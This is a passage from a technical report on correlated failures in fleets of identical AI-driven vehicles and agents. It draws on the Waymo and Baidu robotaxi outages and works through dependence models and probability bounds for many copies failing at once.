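The window should include the time it takes to clear the streets, so one day is a safer choice than one hour. A window that ended when Waymo suspended service, about 55 minutes after requests rose, would have missed most of the reports in the city's records. Dispatchers were still calling the hotline at around 8 PM.

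#### Fixes and the regulators' response

Waymo made two changes to address the overload. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert so that staff can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context. Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, told city supervisors that in a region-wide outage the cars would no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

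Relieving the assistants should prevent a repeat of this queue, but it also removes a human check from every car in the region at once. If the policy misjudges an unusual junction in the dark, no assistant will catch the mistake. The operator should therefore add the new fallback to the trigger list and test it like the old one.

Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the current rulemaking. SFMTA disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that companies would test with city agencies and that would become more demanding as fleets grow. At a hearing in March, city departments wanted Waymo's software to take in their "avoid the area" notices automatically, but the company would not immediately commit to this. Under an existing state law, operators must connect first responders to a human within 30 seconds starting 1 July 2026, according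 to KQED.

### The Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026

The trouble in San Francisco built up over an afternoon, but in Wuhan, China, many of the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of the road on the same evening without any known outside event. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 PM and said nobody was injured (Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026)). A traffic officer put the number at 100 cars or more, and local media reported that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours (Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026)).

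The police gave "system failure" as their preliminary explanation, and Baidu did not comment. On 2 April a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. The Chinese news site FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed.

*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an unofficial Chinese commentary from 凤凰网科技, attributes the outage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a fallback of stopping on the spot. Customer service told a passenger quoted by FintecDaily that the network had failed, which fits this explanation but does not confirm it.

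Waymo's cars could still reach their assistants, but the assistants were too busy to answer in time. If the commentary is right, Baidu's cars lost their network connection. In that case, extra staff would not have kept them moving, and they would have needed a fallback that works without the network, such as pulling over to the side of the road. The reports describe stopped cars only in Wuhan, although Apollo Go operates in more than a dozen cities, so whatever failed may have served only one city. Without an official account, nobody outside the company can tell how far the next such failure would reach.

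China's regulators responded more forcefully than California's. Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day, and the authorities stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles. According to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), the freeze kept every robotaxi company from adding cars, starting new tests or entering new cities. It therefore restricted Baidu's competitors too, although their cars had no part in the failure. Three national agencies also told local governments to review their safety arrangements.

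The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that the review ended in late June and some cities began issuing permits again. By August, passengers could book Apollo Go cars in a few outlying districts of Wuhan. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, addresses the kind of failure the commentary describes. It requires a car's onboard system to control the car safely when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and forbids leaving the problem to remote staff.

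### The stranding of 4 July 2026

Six months after the blackout, Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco again, for different reasons. More than 100,000 people came to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, and closing the bridge and other roads added to the congestion. Dozens of Waymo cars were stuck in traffic around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge (ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026)). More than 30 filled the only parking area for the show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Some ran out of battery, and crews had to tow them away.

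Many people nearby lost phone service, and Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications cannot get help. Koopman added that even with a connection, a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once. Waymo said only that extreme congestion had disrupted several vehicles, so it is unclear how much the phone network contributed.

When the local parts of many copies wear down under the same conditions, they can fail together without any shared component. This risk is easy to miss when filling in a trigger list because each part seems separate. The dead batteries are an example. Each car has its own battery, but cars that wait in the same traffic jam use up their charge over the same few hours.

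The December fixes helped cars recognise a blackout and cross dark junctions, but did not cover the blocked roads and crowds that these cars faced. An operator who fixes one trigger after each incident will keep encountering new ones. It may be better to ask, for each shared resource, what would happen if every copy needed it at once, whatever the reason.

The date of the fireworks was known in advance. As with the flood warnings in the previous section, a yearly average understates the risk on the day. An operator can keep cars away from such an event, but Smith warned in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) that this is only a short-term solution, because people such as hospital staff still need to travel.

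Daniel Lurie, the city's mayor, wrote to the state's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". He asked for proof that driverless fleets can handle large incidents. He also asked for a working manual override, because emergency staff reportedly found that the existing one did not work as designed that night. In Congress, Kevin Mullin proposed a bill that would let officials close areas to driverless cars during an emergency and require the federal road safety regulator to write national emergency standards (KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026)).

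### No evidence yet of traded risk

These incidents show that shared triggers exist and can stop dozens of cars in one evening. None of them shows an optimiser deliberately using up a risk budget. In the blackout, the assistants were overloaded by a rule that people at Waymo had added to make the cars safer and did not adapt in time as the fleet grew. That is closer to an inherited blind spot than to a risk traded for performance. On 4 July, crowds, closed roads and empty batteries caused the trouble, and nothing published suggests that anyone had accepted those risks in exchange for performance. Nobody can classify the Wuhan outage until its cause is public.

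Evidence of traded risk, by contrast, might be an internal estimate of what it would cost to prepare for blackouts, together with a decision to skip that preparation because the policy could meet the per-copy limit without it. Evidence might also come from the retraining test in the previous section.

The three incidents in just over six months also provide little evidence of how often such failures occur, because they involved fleets of different sizes and the press is much more likely to report a hundred stopped cars than five. A power company's records of past outages are a better source than news reports for the probabilities in a trigger list.

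### A filled-in trigger table

The table below applies the procedure to the fleet of 1,000 delivery robots, with a window of one day. The blackout and flood figures come from the previous section, and the others are invented. We assume the robots are prepared for local faults and use a language model to read each order's delivery notes.

| Trigger | Chance per day | Robots reached | Fallback | Robots that stop in the road | Common resource |
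|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City blackout (outside event) | 0.0006 | 1,000 | Stop and ask for help | 1,000 | Remote assistants, phone network |
| Flood (outside event) | 0.0004 | 1,000 | Stop and wait for collection | 1,000 | Recovery crew |
| Fireworks night (outside event) | 1 day a year | 300 | Wait in traffic and ask for help | 100 | Remote assistants, phone network |
| Cloud platform fails (shared infrastructure) | 0.001 | 1,000 | Pull over to the kerb without using the network | 0 | None at first; chargers if it lasts |
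| Faulty update (software update) | 0.0002 | 50, in the first stage of release | Stop until staff undo the update | 50 | Update server |
| A large shop's order template tells couriers to "stop outside" (copied input) | 0.0005 | 400 | None, because the robots do not notice a problem | 400 | Recovery crew |

The table lets us check the per-copy limit. Multiplying each trigger's chance by the share of the fleet that stops, and adding the results, gives the average robot's probability of stopping on a given day. The blackout and the flood together contribute 0.001, which is the whole limit. The fireworks add about 0.00027, the order template 0.0002 and the update 0.00001. The total is about 0.0015, almost 50% over the limit.

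Some entries will be uncertain, especially for services that other companies run. For these, a range is more useful than a single guess. If the operator doesn't know whether a map provider's outage would reach 50 robots or all 1,000, it should write down both numbers and ask the provider how its servers are arranged.

The last column shows where one improvement would help with several triggers. Remote assistants and the phone network appear for both the blackout and the fireworks, so a robot that can get off the road without either would be safer in both. (A later section covers how much emergency help to keep in reserve.) The operator can avoid most of the fireworks risk more easily by keeping the robots away from the show. Otherwise, an average robot has a 10% chance of stopping in the road that night, a hundred times the daily limit.

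## Describing how failures move together

The trigger table lists what can stop the robots. To estimate the chance that 100 or 500 of them stop on the same day, an operator also needs a model of how their failures depend on one another. Engineers, bankers and software researchers have built such models, most of which assume that copies fail independently once the conditions they share are fixed.

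### Independence given the shared scenario

Let X be all the conditions that the copies share in a given window, including the state of the power grid, the weather and the network. Let p(X) be the probability that each copy fails under those conditions. For the robots, it might be 0.0002 on an ordinary day and 1 in a blackout. The model assumes that, given X, the copies fail independently of one another. *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk* (Frey and McNeil, 2003) works out the mathematics for bank loans, where X is the state of the economy and a failure is a borrower's default.

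Let Fᵢ be 1 if copy i fails in the window and 0 if it does not, and suppose again that each copy uses its whole limit. Averaging over scenarios gives the failure probability of a single copy:

ε = E[p(X)]

Two copies in scenario X both fail with probability p(X)², so over all scenarios they both fail with probability E[p(X)²]. The covariance of Fᵢ and Fⱼ is therefore E[p(X)²] − ε², which is the variance of p(X). Dividing it by ε(1 − ε), the variance of one indicator, gives the *failure correlation*:

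ρ = Var(p(X)) / (ε(1 − ε))

The variance of the failure count is Nε(1 − ε)(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which is about 101 for the 1,000 robots at ρ = 0.1.

ρ is easier to picture through the chance that a second copy has failed when one has, which is ε + ρ(1 − ε). With ε = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, this is about 0.101. Someone who checks one particular robot and finds it has stopped should expect about 101 of the other 999 to have stopped that day too.

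The correlation is 0 if p(X) is the same in every scenario, and 1 if p(X) is always either 0 or 1. Identical deterministic copies in identical conditions have a correlation of 1, because they all do the same thing in every scenario. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a real case from a satellite catalogue, in which two programs were supposed to check each other. Both imported the same constants, so no input could make them disagree about a satellite's status code.

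Randomness in the policy lowers the correlation. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two agents that read the same misleading notice may act differently. Local differences also lower it. Suppose blackouts are the only cause of failure, but each robot in a blackout stops with probability 0.6 rather than 1, because some robots are near a radio mast with backup power. If blackouts are rare, ρ is about 0.6. More generally, when one rare scenario causes all the failures, ρ is roughly the share of the fleet that it stops.

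A low correlation does not necessarily make a fleet safer. In the fleet that stops entirely in a power cut on one day in 1,000, the correlation is 1. If each robot also has its own modem that breaks with probability 0.001 per day, the correlation falls to about 0.5, but power cuts still stop all 1,000 robots just as often. The modems lower ρ only by adding local failures, which increase ε.

An operator can calculate ρ from a trigger table by treating each row as a scenario and the share of robots that stop as p(X). The table in the previous section has an ε of about 0.0015 and an E[p(X)²] of about 0.0011, so ρ is about 0.75. Nearly all of E[p(X)²] comes from the blackout and the flood. The fireworks night contributes almost a fifth of ε but only about 2% of E[p(X)²], because its share of 0.1 becomes 0.01 when squared.

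Conditional independence fails when copies affect each other. In the San Francisco blackout, some stopped cars blocked others, so a car's chance of getting stuck depended on how many had already stopped as well as on the state of the grid. Nagaraj and Lee find that when AI agents respond to the rest of the fleet, deferring to one another more under stress can make their failures correlated without any shared shock. Counting a blocked road as part of X can sometimes repair the model. But if the failures themselves create the blockage, a simulation of the whole fleet is more reliable than a formula.

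### Five models of dependence

In a large fleet, the share of copies that fail is close to p(X). For 1,000 robots, the standard deviation of the share around p(X) is at most 1.6 percentage points. Frey and McNeil prove a general version of this for loan portfolios. In a large enough portfolio, the size of a bad loss depends on the distribution of p(X) and grows in proportion to the number of loans. Choosing a model of dependence therefore mostly means choosing a distribution for p(X).

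#### The common shock

In a *common shock* model, a scenario in which every copy fails arrives with probability π. Otherwise, each copy fails independently with a small probability α. This gives

ε = π + (1 − π)α and ρ = π(1 − α) / ε

All N copies fail with probability π + (1 − π)αᴺ, which is nearly π for any large fleet. The fleet with broken modems has π = 0, and the power-cut fleet has α = 0. The model assumes that a shared scenario stops either every copy or none.

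#### The beta factor

Nuclear and process-safety engineers often model joint failures with a common shock and use a single number for the dependence. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling common-cause failures to a 1975 US reactor safety study. In the *beta-factor model*, β is the fraction of a component's failure probability that comes from causes that disable its whole group. The group fails together with probability βε, and each component fails by itself with probability (1 − β)ε. For rare failures, β is almost equal to ρ.

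The model is popular because engineers can estimate β by judgement when they have no data. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which deals with digital control systems in nuclear plants, uses a method in which engineers grade eight aspects of a system, add up the scores and divide by 51,000. The resulting β ranges from 0.001 for the strongest grades in every category to 0.3 for the weakest. For our 1,000 robots, this range would put the daily chance that all of them stop between 1 in a million and 3 in 10,000. The power-cut fleet has a β of 1, which is above the method's maximum, so an operator can grade defences in a similar way but needs a different scale.

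Some shocks stop only part of a group. *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (2024) simulates four emergency generators using a model that separates *lethal shocks*, in which all four fail, from *nonlethal shocks*, in which each fails with a fixed probability. In one simulated run, a generator breaks down on its own and a nonlethal shock then disables two more. Applied to a fleet, this model lets p(X) take three values instead of two. A trigger table allows more, with one value for each row.

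#### The beta-binomial

The *beta-binomial model* lets the severity of a day vary smoothly. It draws p(X) from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b, and then lets each copy fail independently with that probability. Here

ε = a / (a + b) and ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1)

and the probability of exactly k failures is C(N, k) · B(a + k, b + N − k) / B(a, b), where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N and B is the beta function. (Despite the similar name, the model has nothing to do with the beta factor.) For ε = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, a is 0.009 and b is 8.991. On most days p(X) is then almost zero, but it is occasionally a few per cent and very occasionally much more. The model assumes that there is no scenario in which failure is certain.

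#### The Gaussian copula

Banks have long used the *single-factor Gaussian copula*. In fleet terms, imagine that each copy has a hidden strain score

Zᵢ = √r · M + √(1 − r) · Eᵢ

where M is the strain on the whole fleet and Eᵢ is the copy's own. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and all of them are independent. A copy fails when its score is among the highest ε of all possible scores, which for ε = 0.001 means above 3.09. Given M, the failure probability is

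p(M) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(ε) + √r · M) / √(1 − r))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Frey and McNeil show that two widely used credit models, CreditMetrics and KMV, have this structure, usually with several shared factors.

The number r is the correlation between hidden scores, which statisticians call the *tetrachoric correlation*. For rare failures, it is much larger than the failure correlation ρ. At ε = 0.001, a ρ of 0.1 corresponds to an r of about 0.61. An analyst who mistakenly entered a measured ρ of 0.1 as r would put the chance of 100 or more failures at about 3 in a billion, when the correct figure for this model is 0.0017.

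Even with the right r, the model is weak in the extremes. p(M) stays below 1 however high the strain, and the chance that a second copy fails given that the first has failed shrinks towards zero as failures become rarer. *Robust Bernoulli mixture models for credit portfolio risk* (2024) cites critics who fault the Gaussian copula for this weakness, which keeps it from reproducing the way defaults cluster. In Frey and McNeil's simulated portfolio of 400 borrowers, a Student t copula with the same hidden correlations gave about 80 defaults at the 99% quantile, compared with about 58 for the Gaussian.

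#### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Software engineers hoped to make critical programs safer by having several teams write them separately and taking a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, examined what happens when some inputs are harder than others. They considered all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification and let θ(x) be the proportion that would fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on a random input with probability E[θ(x)²]. So they fail independently only if θ(x) is the same for practically every input, and the variance of θ measures how far they are from independence. This is the formula for ρ again, with the input as the shared scenario.

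Eckhardt and Lee give an example with two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another, with probability 0.6. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected from independent tosses. The correlation is only 0.04, and it comes from the shared condition, because the tosses are independent once the condition is set.

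Even small correlations between failures can matter a great deal. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a program fails on average on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the designer wants a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion inputs. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but 17 are needed with the variation in input difficulty assumed in the example, which gives a failure correlation of about 0.03. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could capture the dependence, so they kept the whole distribution of θ in their model.

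AI coding agents show the same effect. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) ran 48 agent-written versions of a program on a million test cases. Versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

A fleet has less variety than Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes, because every robot runs the same program, whereas they draw a new one each time. Their model therefore describes what an operator might get by giving each robot a separately built policy, which a later section considers.

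### Equal correlation, different tails

All five models can match a given ε and ρ, but they then disagree about how many copies fail on a bad day. The table compares three of them. (The beta-factor model gives nearly the same results as the common shock, and the Eckhardt–Lee model does not specify a shape for θ.)

| One day, N = 1,000, ε = 0.001, ρ = 0.1 | Common shock | Beta-binomial | Gaussian copula |
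|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that no copy fails | 41% | 96% | 91% |
| Chance that 10 or more fail | 0.0001 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Chance that 100 or more fail | 0.0001 | 0.0024 | 0.0017 |
| Chance that 500 or more fail | 0.0001 | 0.000004 | 0.00004 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 0.0001 | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ | about 10⁻¹⁰ |

All three fleets average one failure per day, and when a robot has stopped, an average of about 101 others have stopped too. In the common-shock fleet, that second average comes from a one-in-ten chance that all the others have stopped and a nine-in-ten chance that hardly any have. In the beta-binomial fleet, it comes from many bad days with different numbers of failures.

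Which fleet is worse depends on what the city can cope with. If a recovery crew falls behind when ten or more robots stop in a day, the beta-binomial fleet overwhelms the crew about every eight weeks and the common-shock fleet about once in 27 years. If the city fears losing all 1,000 robots at once, only the common-shock fleet is a practical concern.

Frey and McNeil, by contrast, found that the choice of distribution mattered little. They compared four distributions of p(X) with the same average and the same correlation, and these diverged only beyond the 99% quantile. The table partly supports this, since the beta-binomial and the Gaussian copula nearly agree on the chance of ten or more failures. But all four of their distributions were smooth, so none included a scenario in which everyone defaults. The defaults were also only weakly correlated. In a model they fitted to the rating agency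 Standard & Poor's records for 1981 to 2000, the correlation between two firms with the same rating ranged from about 0.0002 to 0.033. A fleet of copies can be far more correlated than that, and a limit on one bad day in 1,000 or 10,000 concerns the part of the distribution where the models diverge.

### Chen's proof and measurements

Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, investigated the same gap for language models. As in the earlier majority-vote example, several different models answer one question, and a system picks one of their answers. The system will be wrong whenever every model is wrong. Developers often judge the benefit of combining models from the average correlation between pairs of them, but Chen shows that they cannot tell from this average how often all the models are wrong.

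#### The proof

Three models are enough to prove that error rates for single models and pairs don't determine how often all the models fail together. In the first case, all three models are right on a quarter of questions and exactly two are wrong on the rest, with each pair equally likely. In the second, exactly one model is wrong on three quarters of questions, with each model equally likely, and all three are wrong on the rest. In both cases, each model is wrong half the time and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, so every statistic computed from single models or pairs is identical. But all three are never wrong together in the first case, and they are wrong together on a quarter of questions in the second. Adding models that err independently extends the example to any larger number. Chen points out that the underlying mathematics is classical.

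The correlation between any two models in this example is zero. Under conditional independence, that would mean that p(X) never varies and all failures are independent, so neither case could occur in a conditionally independent fleet. Even under conditional independence, though, pairwise correlation is not a reliable guide to simultaneous failures. The common-shock and beta-binomial fleets in the table are both conditionally independent and have the same ε and ρ, yet they differ enormously in how often all 1,000 robots stop.

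Chen also proves that a Gaussian copula fitted to pairs gets less accurate as the group grows. If failures actually come from a common shock, the copula is exactly right for two models because it was fitted to pairs. As more models join, the true all-wrong rate levels off at π, but the copula's prediction keeps falling towards zero. For the 1,000 robots, the prediction is too low by a factor of about a million.

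#### The measurements

Chen tested this on 67 models from 21 providers, using MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with open-ended answers. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model answered, a rate of 0.052. The single-factor Gaussian copula predicted 0.021. A version with a separate correlation for each pair of models predicted 0.023, although Chen had to adjust the measured correlations to make them mathematically consistent, which slightly exaggerated the gap. A Clayton copula, which allows for more clustering in the extremes, predicted only 0.026.

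The underestimate grew with the number of models, as the theory predicts. There was no underestimate for random pairs, but for all 67 models together the observed rate was about 2.5 times the single-factor prediction.

An earlier version of the analysis put this ratio at 32 because it made the mistake described above, using the correlation between right-or-wrong outcomes (0.53) where the copula needs the tetrachoric correlation (0.78). This error lowered the predicted rate from 0.021 to 0.0016. Chen says that studies evaluating language models routinely ignore the distinction, so a reader who sees a very large "hidden" risk of joint failure should first check which correlation went into the formula.

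The corrected gap is based on few events. The 95% interval for the all-wrong rate is 0.030 to 0.081, and the 90% interval for the ratio is 1.7 to 3.4. A rate of 0.021 would mean about seven all-wrong problems instead of 17, so the excess is about ten problems. Errors in the answer key could account for some of them, since every model is marked wrong when the key is wrong.

Chen's test on competitive programming guards against this by including only problems where the grading software accepted a known correct solution. All 18 models failed 5 of the 63 problems, about three times the predicted rate (90% interval 1.5 to 6.2). On a harder set of mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 13 of 298. The copula underestimated that rate by a factor of 8.3, but Chen attributes most of the difference from MATH-500 to a lower fitted correlation and puts the ratio at 3.3 when the correlations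 are matched.

Question format also affects how often models all fail together. On a multiple-choice science test, every one of 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. When Chen removed the answer options and put the questions to 18 models, all 18 were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions that could be fully graded. Guessing probably explains much of this difference, because with enough models at least one is likely to pick the right option by luck. Multiple-choice tests of a fleet could therefore hide shared weaknesses that appear when agents have to act freely.

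#### What carries over to copies

The proof concerns only yes-or-no outcomes, so it applies to copies as well as to different models. The warning about the two kinds of correlation also applies to copies, and it matters even more for a fleet because its failures are rarer. Confusing the two makes a moderate difference at an error rate of about one half, but at an error rate of 0.001, a correlation of 0.1 of one kind corresponds to 0.61 of the other.

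An operator can't use 0.052 or the factor of 2.5 to correct a figure for robots, because the measured rates describe how often 67 different models miss a hard mathematics problem. Every model in Chen's tests also faces the same question every time, whereas the robots only occasionally face the same scenario.

In a side result closer to the case of a fleet, Chen found that errors in one model's repeated answers to multiple-choice benchmark questions had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. The randomness in how a language model picks its words therefore lowered the correlation below 1, but not by much. This suggests that if the same misleading notice reaches 600 accounting agents, an operator should not count on chance to make most of them respond differently.

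### Choosing a model

An operator with a good trigger table does not need to choose a formula for p(X), because the table gives its distribution row by row. The table also distinguishes a trigger that stops 50 robots from one that stops all of them. However, it leaves out triggers that nobody has identified. A sensible precaution is to add a row for a common shock, an unknown fault that stops the whole fleet, and to set its probability by judgement, as engineers do with the beta factor. If the operator thinks such faults make up a tenth of the 0.001 limit, the extra row gets a probability of 0.0001 per day.

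The beta-binomial is a better choice when an operator has a long record of failures of many sizes but does not know what caused them. It has only two parameters and is easy to fit. Frey and McNeil recommend maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed record most probable. Even so, ρ is hard to estimate accurately. In their simulations of 20 years of records for borrowers with about a 1% yearly chance of default, the typical error in ρ was nearly half its true value, and simpler methods did worse. Estimating ρ would be even harder for a fleet with one rare shared scenario, because its record may not contain any fleet-wide stops, and the fitted ρ would then be close to zero.

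The Gaussian copula is most useful when copies differ in known ways, for example when robots depend to different degrees on the weather and the phone network. It can handle several shared factors at once and gives reasonable estimates for moderately bad days. It should not be the only basis for estimating how often the whole fleet fails.

Copies in separate groups need a p(X) for each group. If 1,000 robots are spread over 20 cities with independent blackouts, failures may have a correlation of 1 for two robots in the same city and 0 for two in different cities. The average over all pairs is about 0.05, but a common shock with that correlation would stop all 1,000 robots at once, which independent blackouts would almost never do. Frey and McNeil give each group its own sensitivity to a shared factor, which suits cities that share some risks, such as a cloud service outage.

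When the evidence doesn't settle the shape of p(X), it helps to calculate the relevant figure under several models with the same ε and ρ. Suppose the city will accept 100 or more stopped robots on at most one day in 1,000. With ρ = 0.1, the fleet meets this limit under the common-shock model, which gives a probability of 0.0001, but exceeds it under the beta-binomial model, which gives 0.0024. If the city instead requires that all 1,000 robots stop on at most one day in a million, the fleet meets the limit under the beta-binomial model but exceeds it under the common-shock model. In either case, the operator should find out more about how many robots stop on bad days before relying on one model, or use limits that hold for any kind of dependence, which the next section derives.

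## Computing the chance that many copies fail together

The more an operator knows about its fleet, the more precisely it can calculate the chance of 100 stopped robots. The per-copy limit alone gives an upper bound on that chance, however the copies' failures depend on one another. Knowing the correlation between pairs of copies lowers the bound for large failure counts. An operator who knows the distribution of p(X), the failure probability under the conditions the copies share, can calculate the chance itself.

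### Knowing only the per-copy limit

If each copy fails with probability at most ε, the average failure count is at most Nε, however the failures depend on one another. Days with k or more failures contribute at least k × P(K ≥ k) to that average. So k × P(K ≥ k) cannot exceed Nε, which gives

P(K ≥ k) ≤ Nε / k

This is a case of Markov's inequality. It is useful only when k is larger than Nε, because otherwise the right-hand side is 1 or more. For the 1,000 robots, Nε is 1, so the probability that 10 or more stop is at most 0.1, the probability that 100 or more stop is at most 0.01, and the probability that all 1,000 stop is at most 0.001.

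The argument uses only averages, so it holds even when copies block or imitate one another, which an assumption of conditional independence would rule out. But it requires the true failure probability ε. If a blind spot raises that probability from 0.001 to 0.0015, every upper bound rises by 50%.

Without more information, the ceiling cannot be lowered, because for each threshold k there is a fleet that reaches the ceiling exactly. Take k = 100. Suppose that on one day in 100, exactly 100 robots stop, chosen at random from the whole fleet, and that no robot stops on any other day. Each robot then stops with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the fleet meets the per-copy limit, and 100 robots stop together with probability 0.01. For a general k, a day with k stops has probability Nε/k, and a given copy is among those k with probability k/N, so each copy again stops with probability ε.

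The random-100 fleet has 100 or more failures in a day ten times as often as the power-cut fleet, in which all 1,000 robots stop together on one day in 1,000. Both fleets average one failure a day, so days with 1,000 failures must be rarer than days with 100. Complete dependence is therefore not the worst case for every threshold. If the city's recovery crews can handle at most 99 stopped robots, the random-100 fleet overwhelms them more often.

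The same mistake is possible in finance, where assuming complete dependence does not generally give an upper bound on value-at-risk (*VaR-Efficient Portfolios for a Class of Super- and Sub-Exponentially Decaying Assets*). Wang and Zitikis (2018), in *Weak comonotonicity*, show that a combination of losses moving together and losses moving in opposite directions can maximise it. The random-100 fleet has both kinds of dependence. A bad day raises every robot's risk, but because the total is fixed at 100, each robot that stops makes it slightly less likely that any other does.

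No fleet can reach the ceiling at every threshold. The average failure count equals P(K ≥ 1) + P(K ≥ 2) + … + P(K ≥ N), so a fleet that did would average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5 failures a day instead of one. For example, a fleet that reaches the ceiling at 100 failures never has more than 100.

Ordinary shared scenarios can come close to the ceiling, without the artificial condition that exactly 100 robots stop on the same day. In *Universal concentration for sums under arbitrary dependence*, Louart and Tan (2026) prove a bound for sums of any random variables. For a fleet, it limits the chance that a share t or more of the copies fail to ε/t, whatever the fleet's size. They show that large groups can come close to this bound when a single shared event raises every member's risk and the members then behave independently. For the robots, this could be a storm that comes on one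 day in 120 and stops each robot independently with probability 0.12. The chance that at least 100 robots stop on any given day is then about 0.008, close to the ceiling of 0.01.

#### Copies with different failure probabilities

Suppose 50 older robots each fail with probability 0.018 and the other 950 with probability 0.0001. Together they average 0.995 failures a day, so the simple formula still gives a ceiling of about 0.01 on the probability of 100 or more failures. But even if all 50 older robots fail, reaching 100 failures requires at least 50 of the others to fail too. Those 950 average only 0.095 failures a day, so that probability is at most 0.095 / 50 = 0.0019.

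In general, one leaves out the j riskiest copies, divides the sum of the remaining failure probabilities by k − j, and picks the j from 0 to k − 1 that gives the lowest result. This formula gives the best possible bound when only the individual probabilities are known. *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables* (2019) credits it to Morgenstern and Rüger.

The formula also works for two copies. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) considers two AI models that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. However their errors are related, this rate can't exceed 5%. The simple formula would give a higher limit of 7.5%.

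### Adding the correlation between pairs

Two copies both fail with probability P₂ = ε² + ρε(1 − ε), where ρ is the failure correlation. A fleet of N copies contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and a day with k failures contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs in which both copies fail. Counting pairs instead of copies in the earlier argument gives

P(K ≥ k) ≤ N(N − 1)P₂ / (k(k − 1))

An operator can use whichever of the two ceilings is lower.

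| Highest possible chance, N = 1,000, ε = 0.001 | 10 or more fail | 100 or more fail | All 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ε known | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Correlation at most 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Correlation exactly 0 for every pair | 0.011 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Full independence (exact value) | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ | 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ |

If the correlation is known to be at most 0.1, the upper limit on the chance that all 1,000 robots fail together falls by a factor of ten. The limit on the chance of 100 or more failures doesn't change, because the random-100 fleet, which reaches that limit, has a correlation of only 0.098. The three models compared in the previous section, all with a correlation of 0.1, give a chance of 100 or more failures between 0.0001 and 0.0024. The true chance could be four times the highest of these.

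Failures can be uncorrelated in every pair of copies and still be far from fully independent, so testing each pair for correlation can miss the risk that many copies fail together. In *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020) found the exact maximum for this risk among identical copies with uncorrelated pairs, and the fleets that reach it. In the worst such fleet of 100 robots, exactly one robot fails on 99% of days, none fail on almost all the other days, and all 100 fail on about one day in 10,000.

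A record of seemingly independent failures can also mislead an operator. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (De Vecchi, Nendel and Streicher, 2024) describes a bank with 1,000 borrowers, each with a 1% chance of defaulting in a given year and a correlation of at most 0.1 with any other. With these figures, the borrowers could default independently in 999 years out of 1,000 and all default together in the remaining one. The bank's once-in-1,000-years loss would then be all 1,000 loans, but a calculation based only on the years of independent defaults would put it at 20. A bank with 30 years of records has a 97% chance of never having seen a year in which all the borrowers defaulted together.

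### Knowing how p(X) varies

If copies fail independently once the shared conditions are fixed, and the operator knows how likely each set of conditions is, it can calculate the tail directly:

P(K ≥ k) = Σ P(X = x) × P(Binomial(N, p(x)) ≥ k)

For each shared scenario x, including an ordinary day when nothing unusual happens, the operator calculates the chance that k or more of N independent copies fail, then multiplies it by the probability of that scenario. Adding these products over all the scenarios gives the overall chance that k or more copies fail together.

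In a large fleet, the formula becomes simpler because, as the previous section noted, the share that fails is close to p(X). *Regulatory Capital Modelling for Credit Risk* (2014) proves this for loans by applying the law of large numbers once the conditions are fixed. Averaging over the conditions then gives

P(K/N ≥ t) → P(p(X) ≥ t) as N grows

for every share t that p(X) does not equal exactly with positive probability. In other words, the tail of a large fleet is the tail of p(X). If blackouts that stop 30% or more of the robots come on one day in 2,000, then 30% or more of the fleet will stop about that often, whether it has 1,000 robots or a million.

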